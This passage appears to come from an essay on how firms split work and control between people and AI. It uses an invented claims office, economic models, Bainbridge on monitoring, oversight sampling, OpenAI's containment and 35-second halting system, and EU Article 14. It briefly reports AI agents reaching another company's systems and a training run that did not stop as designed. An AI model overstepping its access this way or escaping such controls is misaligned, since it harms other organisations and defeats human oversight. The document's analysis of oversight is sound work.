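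Restrepo finds that machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. Suppose machines did half of the essential tasks and people did the rest. As computing power grew, output in the machines' half would rise while output in the people's half stayed the same, and the shortage would hold back everything else. Machines would therefore have to join in the people's half, even though comparative advantage seems to suggest that each side should specialise. On a smaller scale, if calls at the claims office kept increasing until the clerks could not take any more, the machine would have to make calls as well as settle claims.

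From then on, people earn the value of the computing power they save. In Restrepo's model, workers move to whichever of their tasks would take the most computing to replace. The clerk would therefore handle calls (0.4 of a machine hour) rather than claims (0.1), and earn the value of that 0.4. Supplementary work that stays entirely with people pays less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise somebody would automate it. Output grows with computing power but wages don't, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

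Total wages are nevertheless at least as high as before AI. Restrepo reasons that a group of workers could always withdraw and produce what they used to produce, so a competitive economy can't pay workers as a whole less than that. The clerk's 80p helps show how this could be true. If every insurer can buy machine hours at £2, competition should push the price of settling a claim down towards 2p. Her 80p would then buy 40 settled claims, as many as her £40 did before and more than the ten she could settle in an hour by herself.

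Her wage is too low to live on only if rent and food do not become cheaper in the same way. Restrepo and Epoch AI disagree about whether they will. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if workers and machines compete for other scarce resources, but he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy too. Epoch AI expects those resources to run short eventually. Even if Restrepo is right, his result concerns the total, and people with particular skills can still lose.

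How quickly workers lose out depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If nobody yet knows how to automate a task, employment in it falls suddenly once somebody finds a method, and workers who had no other task left take an immediate pay cut. In an office that rents its machine, this might happen when a software update handles telephone calls much better than the previous version.

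*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes the assumption about physical work. Human labour then remains necessary if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. If computing power has an upper limit, the task need only be very expensive to automate. This might protect someone who lifts floorboards to look for a leak, but not a desk clerk.

### Ide and Talamàs on who handles the exceptions

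Restrepo's model has no firms with managers and staff. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) starts from how firms organise knowledge. In its model, a worker faces a problem of unknown difficulty and solves it if she knows enough. Otherwise she can ask an expert, which takes some of the expert's time. Firms therefore put less knowledgeable people on routine problems and keep experts for the exceptions.

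Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge. They assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, but that people and machines together still can't do all the available work.

| Type of AI | What happens to people's work | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone, knows as much as routine workers | Some people move from routine cases to exceptions | The most knowledgeable, and the least knowledgeable only if the AI is good enough |
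| Works alone, knows as much as experts | Some experts move back to routine cases | The most and the least knowledgeable |
| Gives advice only | People keep all the routine cases | Mainly the least knowledgeable |

People whose knowledge matches that of an AI that works alone always lose, because it replaces them exactly.

Suppose an expert can solve 95 percent of cases, machines can solve 80 percent, and answering a machine's question takes her half as long as handling a case. In the time she would need to attempt one case herself, she can support ten machines and raise the number of cases they solve from 8 to 9.5 out of ten. If the machines improve to 90 percent, she can support twenty of them, but she raises their total only from 18 to 19. At 95 percent she adds nothing. In this model, sending exceptions to a person therefore makes sense only while that person can solve cases the machines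 cannot.

In the main model, people who know less than the machines still have jobs because there is always more work to do. In an extension where computing power exceeds the available work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed. An insurer is closer to that extension than a software company might be, because the number of burst pipes limits how many claims its clerks have to process.

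Under the model, a designer can also choose to limit the machine to giving advice. This would help an office's less expert clerks, but total output would be lower than if the machine also worked alone. The office should defend its choice as a decision about who should benefit.

### Gans and Goldfarb on tasks whose quality multiplies

Both of those models allow human and machine output to be added together. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb study jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one bad part can ruin an otherwise good product. The name comes from the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

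Suppose settling a claim properly requires reading the policy, valuing the damage and talking to the claimant. A clerk does each with a quality of 0.90, where 1 is perfect, so the result is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.73. A machine then takes over the reading and the valuing at 0.99 each. If nothing else changed, the result would rise to 0.88. But the clerk now has more time for each claimant, and if this raises the quality of her conversations to 0.95, the result is 0.93.

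In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans calls this the focus mechanism. Automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable, because the worker does the remaining work better and because its quality now multiplies that of better work elsewhere in the job. A designer who goes through the tasks one by one, assigning the machine each task it could do, would miss both effects. For example, a machine that handled conversations at 0.93 would do better than the overworked clerk but worse than the clerk with time to listen.

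When the machine is better than the clerk even with that extra time, improving the other two tasks increases the gain from replacing her, because the three values are multiplied. Replacing her 0.95 with a machine's 0.99 improves the result by 3 percentage points when the other two tasks are at 0.90, and by 4 when they are at 0.99. The focus mechanism is therefore a good reason to redesign a clerk's job before automating the last part of it, but only a temporary reason to keep her in it. Gans says that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible.

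### Handovers and checking

The calculation for telephone calls assumed that passing a call to the clerk takes no time. The machine would need three minutes to handle a call itself. If it spends one minute per call briefing her and reading her notes, her eight calls save it 16 minutes an hour instead of 24, and her hour is worth about £27 instead of £40. If the handover takes three minutes, she saves it no time. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* also objects to the optimistic case on the grounds that explaining a job to a person may take longer than an AI would need to do it. The jobs left for people may also change too quickly for anyone to learn them.

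Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that this can overturn comparative advantage. They model work as a sequence of steps. When a machine does several steps in a row, a person checks only the last result, so an extra step adds no checking unless it causes a failure. Suppose processing a claim takes three steps, and a clerk needs 3 minutes to check the machine's output. The machine always gets the first and last steps right, but the middle one only nine times in ten. The clerk can do the middle step by hand in 2 minutes.

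| Arrangement | Clerk's time |
|---|---|
| Middle step considered alone, done by hand | 2 minutes |
| Middle step considered alone, done by the machine and checked | 3.3 minutes on average |
| All three steps, with the middle one done by hand | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 minutes |
| All three steps done by the machine and checked once | 3.3 minutes on average |

The clerk is the better choice for the middle step considered alone, but not when the designer also considers the steps on either side. Demirer and colleagues find a similar pattern in data on American occupations. People are more likely to leave a step to AI in occupations where AI also does the neighbouring steps, and they hand over fewer steps when those suited to AI are scattered through a job. The evidence is only suggestive, partly because a language model generated the order of the steps.

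Handover costs can thus favor leaving a task with a clerk while people do most of the surrounding work, and favor automating it once machines do most of that work. Learning has a similar effect. According to *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task can make a worker better at related ones, so it can be worth leaving her some work that a machine could do. For example, a clerk who decides a few claims a day may explain refusals better. This reason for leaving her the work disappears when the machine can take over the whole group of related tasks.

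*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, in reply to Restrepo, that the real limit on growth is the cost of human verification, because unchecked machines can produce work that only looks useful. It predicts that people will concentrate on setting aims, verifying results and taking on liability. But verification is also a cognitive task, so once a machine does it better, liability is the only reason left to give it to a person.

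### Demand for a human provider

A better machine doesn't satisfy a customer who wants to deal with a person. Susskind gives the example of chess. Computers have beaten the best human players for decades, but the game is as popular as ever because spectators care who is playing. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects this kind of demand to grow. He thinks that as automation makes ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more on things whose value depends on the person providing them, and workers will move into those jobs as they once moved from farms to factories and offices.

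Restrepo is less sure, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless machine matched the best therapists and knew the patient perfectly. He treats the human touch as something that enough computing power can make up for, at a price.

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested the preference with real money. Participants designed computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and an AI working without human direction designed others. In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game and 37 cents for a human-designed one. They would also pay less for games by professional creatives than for the AI's. Across the experiments, buyers would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. The difference between those two premiums could easily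 be due to chance. Both amateurs and professionals had expected to beat the AI.

Buyers in this experiment never met the designers, and a one-minute game has little in common with a conversation about a burned kitchen. The result is therefore a better guide to work that customers don't see than to work that involves talking with them. It gives little support to an insurer that keeps clerks deciding claims in a back office in the hope that customers will pay for a "decided by a person" label.

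For telephone calls, the office can work out how strongly claimants would have to prefer the clerk to justify her cost. She costs £30 an hour and, with machine hours at £2, saves 80p. Spread over eight calls, the £29.20 difference means claimants would have to value speaking to her £3.65 a call more than speaking to the machine. The office could find out whether they do by offering both services at different prices. If enough claimants pay the difference, the office has a reason to keep her even if the machine is better at the calls, although their preference might change as they get used to machines.

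### Legal duties and independent checks

Susskind also describes moral limits, where people think a human being ought to make a judgement even if a machine would do it more efficiently. When the law makes this a duty that only a person can hold, a machine can't replace the person, so the price of a machine hour doesn't limit what the work is worth. This reason for using a person lasts as long as the law does, but it covers only the duty itself. For example, a rule that a person must approve refusals doesn't require people to value the damage or draft the letters.

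An independent check can be useful even if the checker is less accurate than the machine. In the office's earlier test, clerks decided 92 percent of claims correctly and the machine 95 percent. Suppose the clerks and the machine decide all 1,000 claims separately and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 122 claims, including 46 of the machine's 50 mistakes. A second copy of the machine would tend to repeat the mistakes and so reveal few of them.

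The check is expensive, though. At £7.50 a claim, having clerks decide every claim and then re-examine those where they disagree with the machine costs £8,415 a day. That is £183 for each mistake found, even if the second look always gives the right answer. An ordinary mistake costs the office £200, so the check is barely worth doing. If the machine's accuracy improves to 99.5 percent, the cost rises to nearly £1,800 per mistake. The check would be even less effective if some claims were hard for both the clerks and the machine.

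A small random sample remains more useful, because it can reveal a fault that affects many claims at once. Suppose burst pipes are a tenth of all claims, and an update makes the machine wrongly refuse every one. If clerks decide 40 random claims a day, at a cost of £300, the day's sample has a more than 98 percent chance of including at least one burst pipe. The clerks don't have to be better than the machine at deciding claims to notice that it is refusing all the burst-pipe ones.

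Another company's machine might check the work for less than clerks do, as long as it does not share the first machine's fault. Models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes, so the office would have to test for this before relying on the second machine. The lasting reason to keep clerks is that the office needs a check that fails in different ways from the machine, and it should use them until it can show that something else meets that need.

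## Deciding who controls the work

An office that keeps clerks as a check on its machine must also decide what they may do about a fault, such as report it, reverse the decision or stop the machine. In *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, Grote, Parker and Crowston define control as understanding what is happening and being able to influence it in predictable ways. By this definition, a clerk has control over a claim if she can see which facts the machine used, predict what it will do with them and change the result.

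She can have one of these abilities without the others. An override button gives her influence but doesn't show her why the machine refused the claim, while a complete record of its reasoning might explain the refusal but leave her unable to change it. In the crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, the pilots lacked influence because they could not override flawed software. Grote and colleagues think that AI weakens control even for its developers, because it is the first technology that people fundamentally reshape by using it.

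### Bainbridge on monitoring and taking over

Once a process runs automatically, the operator's two remaining jobs are to monitor the automatic system and to take over when it isn't working. Bainbridge, who wrote about process plants and aircraft, argued that automation makes both jobs harder than they look.

Taking over requires skill, and operators lose skill when they stop running the plant themselves. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions. One who is out of practice overshoots, and then can't tell whether the dial is swinging because of the original fault or the last correction. The operator also doesn't know the current state of the plant well. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who answers an alarm has to act at once on very little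 information. And because the alarm sounds only when something has gone wrong, the operator needs more skill than usual.

Monitoring is harder than it seems. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators therefore need an alarm system, but someone must still notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can correct it, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

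The last step of the argument applies most directly to machines that think better than people. A firm installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer decides faster and takes more into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the firm automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, it has little reason to rely on that judgement to pick out the bad ones.

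Air France flight 447 shows how quickly the difficulties of taking over can combine. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable speeds, the autopilot disconnected and left two co-pilots to fly by hand, at night and in turbulence, while the captain was resting. The flight computers also dropped some of their usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings no longer produce enough lift. One co-pilot pulled the nose up and mostly kept it there. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

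French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, and that the crew never identified the stall. The stall warning may have confused them further. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the reading, so it could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar aircraft and flown on safely, so automation alone doesn't explain the crash. This crew had influence over the aircraft throughout but didn't understand what it was doing.

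Bainbridge's remedies depend on how easily a system can stop and how quickly its failures develop. An aircraft, for example, can't stop in mid-air to let its crew think. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where the process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. A claims machine is in the first group, since a claim can usually wait until the afternoon. The claims office can therefore avoid most of the trouble with sudden takeovers, but the argument about monitoring still applies in full.

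### Who is at the source of a fault

The principle of control at source suggests that whoever is nearest a problem should have the power to intervene. *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance* (Wall, Corbett and colleagues, 1990) supports this. Computer-controlled assembly machines stood idle for less time after their operators took over most fault-fixing from engineers and other specialists.

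Two later studies help to explain the gain. In *Operator work design and robotics system performance*, Wall, Jackson and Davids (1992) studied a robotics line where a new payment system led operators to take more responsibility for faults. They compared 101 shifts before the change with 127 after it. At first the line ran for longer because operators restarted it sooner after each fault. Later it improved further because they prevented faults, which required learning why the faults kept happening, whereas responding quickly only required being nearby. Pay had changed too, as on the composite coal face in Durham, so the extra responsibility may not explain all of the improvement.

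Giving people more responsibility can also fail to help. *Realizing the potential of empowerment* (2001) describes a scheme that gave operators more responsibility for faults but did not bring the expected improvement, apparently because they received too little feedback on the results. The researchers then designed prompt, specific feedback on the faults that operators could correct.

The operator at the machine was usually best placed to see a fault in these factories, but in the claims office the machine will often detect a variance first. It can detect a missing invoice as soon as a claim arrives, and if it can also write to the claimant, control at source means letting it request the invoice itself. Sending each request to a clerk for approval would bring back the specialist arrangement, with the clerk in the distant engineer's role.

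The machine may not detect a fault in its own judgement. Suppose it has misinterpreted the court's new definition of "sudden damage". It will not flag its refusals as unusual, because they are correct under its own interpretation. The first to notice may be a clerk who takes calls in one morning from three families whose burst-pipe claims were refused, which makes the telephone the source of this variance. Wall's factory studies suggest that it would be better to let that clerk pause all burst-pipe refusals immediately than to give her a form to send to the software supplier. The 2001 study adds that she should find out afterwards whether the pause was justified.

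### Approving, watching or setting limits

The office can give its staff control in three main ways. A clerk can approve each decision before it takes effect. She can watch the machine and intervene when something looks wrong. Or the office can set an operating envelope, meaning limits on the machine's inputs, actions or operating conditions, and have a clerk check a sample of its decisions afterwards. The table applies these options to the invented office, with 1,000 claims a day, a machine that settles 100 an hour and a clerk who needs three minutes to check a decision.

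| | Approve each decision | Watch and intervene | Set an envelope and check 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time a day | 50 hours | 10 hours, as long as the machine runs | 5 hours, plus time to set the limits |
| Cost at £30 an hour | £1,500 | £300 | £150 |
| What the person must know | Enough to decide the claim herself | What normal work looks like today, and how to stop it | Where the machine is reliable, and what its faults look like |
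| Conditions it needs | Decisions that can wait | Visible warning signs, and time to act on them before the harm is done | Limits that the machine cannot change, and errors that the office can afford or undo |
| How failure shows | As near-total agreement | As late intervention, often after long quiet periods | As errors inside the limits, until a sample or a complaint reveals them |

Approval can fail without a manager noticing, even though it seems to give people the most control. If the office has one clerk approve all of a day's decisions, she has 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. She can't read a file in that time, so she will approve nearly everything. A manager who sees 99 percent agreement can't tell whether the machine has become very accurate or the clerk has stopped reading. Giving her the full three minutes for each decision doesn't guarantee better results. The office's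 earlier reviewer had that much time and still lowered the number of right decisions from 950 to 934.

The manager could test the clerk by planting decisions known to be wrong. Bainbridge warned against raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. The manager should therefore plant only a few such decisions and tell the clerk about them afterwards.

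A clerk who watches the machine can't check every claim, because it settles 100 an hour and she can read 20. Instead, she watches totals and alarms for signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in refusals. She needs to know what a normal day looks like, and she needs permission to stop the machine before she has proved that anything is wrong. The vigilance experiments suggest that her attention will fade on a quiet day. Watching therefore suits work in which an automatic alarm can detect the trouble and a person has time to decide what it means, but it is a poor choice where harm follows within seconds.

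An office can use different arrangements for different kinds of claims. It could require approval to refuse a fire claim, where mistakes are rare but very expensive, and use limits and sample checks for cracked-window claims.

### What a sample of 100 can catch

The sample saves 45 hours a day compared with full approval, and what the office gives up is the chance to stop each mistake before it takes effect. How soon it notices a new fault depends on three numbers: the share of decisions that the fault affects (*p*), the chance that the reviewer recognises an affected decision on reading it (*d*), and the size of the sample (*n*). The chance of catching at least one case is

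1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

Suppose a fault affects 2 percent of decisions. A reviewer who recognises every case has an 87 percent chance of catching at least one in a sample of 100. If she recognises only half of them, the chance falls to 63 percent, and she would have to read 200 decisions to get back to 87 percent.

The fault spoils 20 decisions a day until someone catches it. The reviewer who recognises half the cases will find her first one, on average, after about 32 wrong decisions. That delay is tolerable for small payments, which the office can correct, but it would not be for decisions to cut off someone's medicine.

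Even if the reviewer catches one case, she may not recognize the new fault. The machine already gets 5 percent of claims wrong, so a day's sample usually contains about five mistakes. The new fault adds about two, but chance alone could easily produce seven on any single day. If she only counts errors, she may need ten days of samples before the total, about 70 instead of 50, clearly indicates a problem. She will notice it much sooner if she records the type of each error and sees that two burst-pipe refusals result from the same misreading.

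Random samples often miss rare faults. A fault that affects one decision in 1,000 has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a day's sample, which is why the office earlier gave its ten largest refusals to a clerk regardless of the machine's confidence.

The value of *d* will probably fall as machines improve, since the remaining mistakes will look more like good work. Bainbridge's last objection applies again, because the reviewer is judging decisions by a machine that decides better than she does. But reviewing a sample frees her from time pressure, and Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. The office can also ask her questions that do not require her to outthink the machine, such as whether it used this year's policy wording and whether it had the note of the telephone call. A clerk can answer both correctly even if she would have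 decided the claim less well than the machine.

### Operating envelopes

The term "envelope" comes from robotics, where it means the space a robot works in. A factory can keep people safe by fencing off that space, even if nobody understands the robot's software. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Danish Business Authority applied this idea to AI models whose reasoning people could not inspect. It set clear boundaries on what the models could do, selected their training data carefully, and controlled their inputs and where their outputs went. This allowed it to use more accurate models that nobody could fully explain.

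With an envelope, the manager gives up some understanding of each decision but can predict how far things can go wrong. The claims office might let the machine pay burst-pipe and theft claims of up to £1,000, under policy wordings that the office has already tested it on, and require it to hand staff any claim that involves an injury. If a fault made every payment wrong, the loss could not exceed £1,000 × 100 claims an hour × the number of hours before someone stopped the machine. The manager can work out this figure without knowing how the machine reasons.

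This kind of limit works only against harms that somebody thought of. A cap on payments doesn't stop the machine from wrongly refusing every small claim, which may leave hundreds of families without money for repairs. The office would need another limit for that, perhaps letting the machine pay claims by itself but requiring a clerk to confirm any refusal. Limits also go out of date. When policy wording changes, someone has to decide whether the old tests still apply, because a machine outside its tested conditions may keep producing confident decisions.

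Limits can work even when the supervisor is no cleverer than the machine, so they will remain effective for longer than approval as machines improve. This is true only if something other than the machine enforces them. If the payment system rejects anything above £1,000, the cap holds even when the machine misjudges a claim. A cap that is only an instruction to the machine relies on the machine's own judgement, which is what the office wants to guard against.

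### Containment and halting at OpenAI

*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how OpenAI applies limits of this sort to models it does not yet trust and loosens them in three stages. In research, models work in isolated environments with restricted privileges, and the most advanced ones train without live internet access. Employees then use the models for practical work, and finally outside customers do. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates both the model and the safeguards, and the model needs a safety review before it can advance. During training, the company relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it is less certain then that a model will behave as intended. It also has teams of its strongest models test the containment continuously, so people no longer do all of the testing.

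The company adopted many of these measures after its agents reached another company's systems in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by August, software was inspecting model activity as it happened and passing possible problems to automated investigators. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. When an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and are supposed to pause the activity if they can't.

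This rule sensibly lets a supervisor stop a machine unless somebody can show that it is behaving properly. A supervisor who first had to prove the machine wrong would need much more expertise and would have little power over a machine that is faster and better informed.

A case in September showed that a company can detect a problem quickly but be slow to stop it. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor on a training run raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. In the claims office, the same delay would let another 250 claims through, or up to £250,000 in payments at the £1,000 limit.

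In November OpenAI introduced a central halting system called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that whenever a research job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model first checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. A stop order ends the output within 35 seconds, about as long as the claims machine takes to settle one claim. OpenAI built the check into the software that runs the models rather than the researchers' own code, which changes often and varies from team to team. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails, so the work stops instead of continuing unsupervised. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that can stop without much loss, and a research job usually can.

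CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitor has decided to stop the job. In the September case, most of the delay came before that decision. A faster switch helps reduce that delay only if the monitor may use it without waiting for a person, which OpenAI now allows in serious cases, or if staff know exactly when they must use it. OpenAI has not published how often it uses the system or how many false alerts have stopped useful work, so outsiders can't tell whether staff use the switch freely enough for it to matter.

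### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop the system and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These requirements match the three parts of control fairly closely.

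The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, days before they were due to apply on 2 August. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that will enforce the rules. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

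The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, but deciding a claim for a burst pipe doesn't obviously fit. The list also covers managing workers, including task allocation and performance evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A European office whose machine assigned claims to clerks and rated their work might therefore need human oversight of those tasks, even if it needed none for the machine's decisions on claims.

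Critics object that an organisation can satisfy such a law on paper. Article 14 requires that people be *able* to understand, monitor and override the system, and a clerk with only 29 seconds for each claim can appear to meet that requirement because she has a screen, a training certificate and a stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that the button works, but whether the clerk would press it at the right moment depends on her workload, her knowledge and what happened to the last person who stopped the machine.

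*Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI and pays too little attention to design and context as causes of over-reliance. It also says that a duty to make people aware of a bias is difficult to enforce. Awareness seems a weak remedy in any case, because a clerk who knows that people trust machines too much may still have no time to read the file.

The objection is about how organisations might comply with the duty, and it doesn't show that the duty is useless. A law that gives a clerk the right to stop the machine also gives her a defence when her manager complains about the queue. But an organisation that wants to know whether its oversight works has to measure it, for example by recording how many planted errors reviewers find and how long it takes to stop the machine after the first alert. A regulator can likewise use the sampling formula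 to ask what size of fault an organisation's checks would probably find within a week.

### Keeping control regardless of results

Article 14 treats oversight as a way to reduce harm. On that reasoning, an office that found its reviewers caused more harm than they prevented would have no reason to keep them. Many people would disagree, because they think humans should keep control of machines even when this makes the results worse.

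The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave this view prominence on 30 November 2026, when he told a parliamentary committee that nations should unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the plan to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Issues in Science and Technology's *Maintaining Control Over AI*, which carried replies to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, discussed the idea in 2021, before the current alarm.

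Burnham makes two arguments, one about results and the other about who has the right to decide. On results, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This argument would lose its force if someone produced that evidence. Burnham also said that elected governments serving the public must shape the future of AI, and this argument would still apply however accurate machines became.

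The two arguments need different evidence. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected are evidence against the belief that adding a person to a more accurate machine usually improves its decisions, but they don't test whether people are entitled to the final say. Believing in that entitlement is also no basis for promising fewer mistakes.

Giving people the right to decide also doesn't settle which decisions they must make. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development, which could mean that people approve everything or only that they can intervene at any point. The claims office can keep the right to set the machine's aims, limit its actions and stop it without having a clerk approve each payment for a cracked window. Full review costs the office £1,500 a day and, leaving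 aside rare and very expensive mistakes, results in 16 fewer right decisions. Setting limits and checking a sample costs £150 a day and leaves the machine's ordinary decisions alone.

This solution has a weakness. If the machine understands insurance much better than the managers do, they may come to rely on its advice when setting its limits, and their control could become as nominal as the clerk's 29-second approval. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, proposed a more drastic answer on the day Burnham spoke. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that Altman wants limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. OpenAI added that it would be better to forgo superintelligence than to risk losing control of the future. That is an unusually open statement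 of what people might have to give up to keep control, although OpenAI's critics will want to see whether the company keeps to it when a competitor moves ahead.

The people who have control don't always bear the harm it causes. If the office insists on human approval of every claim as a matter of principle, its managers keep their authority and 16 more claimants a day get the wrong answer. Some of those claimants may also prefer to live in a society where people make such decisions, but nobody has asked them. A designer who defends human control for its own sake ought to find out whether they do.

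## Deciding who answers for the results

When the claims office wrongly refuses to pay for a burst pipe, the family will want someone to explain the decision and correct it. Accountability is the duty to give that explanation. Responsibility is the wider moral and legal question of who should answer for an outcome, whether or not anyone has assigned them that duty.

Managers and designers have long held that people should answer only for what they can control. Cherns's principle of power and authority is that workers who command resources also accept responsibility for using them well. Matching responsibility to control is partly a matter of fairness, but it is also practical, because blaming a clerk for a decision she could not change won't improve the next one.

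Research gives this some support. Grote and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which accountability caused less strain among people who had more say over their work. They also cite a review of experiments which found that having to justify a decision reduced people's biases only if they understood those biases. So a clerk who doesn't realise she trusts the machine too much won't trust it less just because a manager makes her sign for the result.

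Capable machines make the principle hard to apply because they divide control among several people. The clerk can reverse a decision but may be unable to follow the reasons for it. The developer knows how the machine learned but can't predict what it will do with a particular claim. The manager chose the machine and set its limits but may understand it less than the clerk or the developer does. *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar example. A company that commissions an AI system usually answers for the quality of the training data, although it knows too little about the technology to judge what quality the system needs.

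### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for what they do. He started from the usual view that a person is responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she can know how it will behave and influence it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine can predict its behaviour and the operator can follow the manual, so one of them answers for any harm. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes in ways that depend on what it encounters, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that people must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ways of assigning responsibility no longer cover every case.

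Other philosophers deny that there is a gap, or that it matters. Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can control the outcome without controlling each thing the weapon does. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices, such as asking for reasons and demanding amends, which he thinks people can still use when a machine does harm. Peter Königs asks in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022) what would be so bad about a gap.

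Much of this disagreement depends on what someone must be able to predict to be held responsible. The manager of the invented claims office knows from the test that the machine will get about 50 of tomorrow's 1,000 claims wrong, though nobody there knows which ones. She can answer for accepting that number of errors, for the checks she set up and for compensating the claimants. Matthias's argument works better for harm of a kind that nobody had reason to expect, such as an agent breaking into a server while looking up statistics. Even then, the excuse works only for a while, because after a few such incidents every developer has reason to expect another.

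### Blame for the nearest person

Despite Matthias's worry that people would find nobody to hold responsible, in practice they often find somebody, though not always the right person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, examines several accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. Elish found that the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, protecting the system as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision.

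Two of her cases are Air France flight 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. At Three Mile Island, a control-panel light went out when the controls signalled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators still received much of the blame. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

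Elish chose well-known accidents, so her work shows how blame can fall on the wrong person but not how often it does. Operators also make real mistakes, as Uber's driver did when she streamed a television programme on her phone. But her employer had assigned her to watch a car that mostly drove itself, and the vigilance experiments had long since shown that people are bad at this.

The claims office could easily create its own moral crumple zone. If one clerk signs all of a day's decisions, she will answer for about 50 wrong ones, though she has only 29 seconds for each file.

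### Matching control with accountability

Grote and colleagues address both worries in a theory published in the *Academy of Management Review* in 2026. They use the definition of control given earlier and take their definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as an employer, a regulator, a court or the general public. The forum can question and judge the actor, who may then face consequences. In the theory, control enables people to prevent harm, and accountability gives them a motive to do so.

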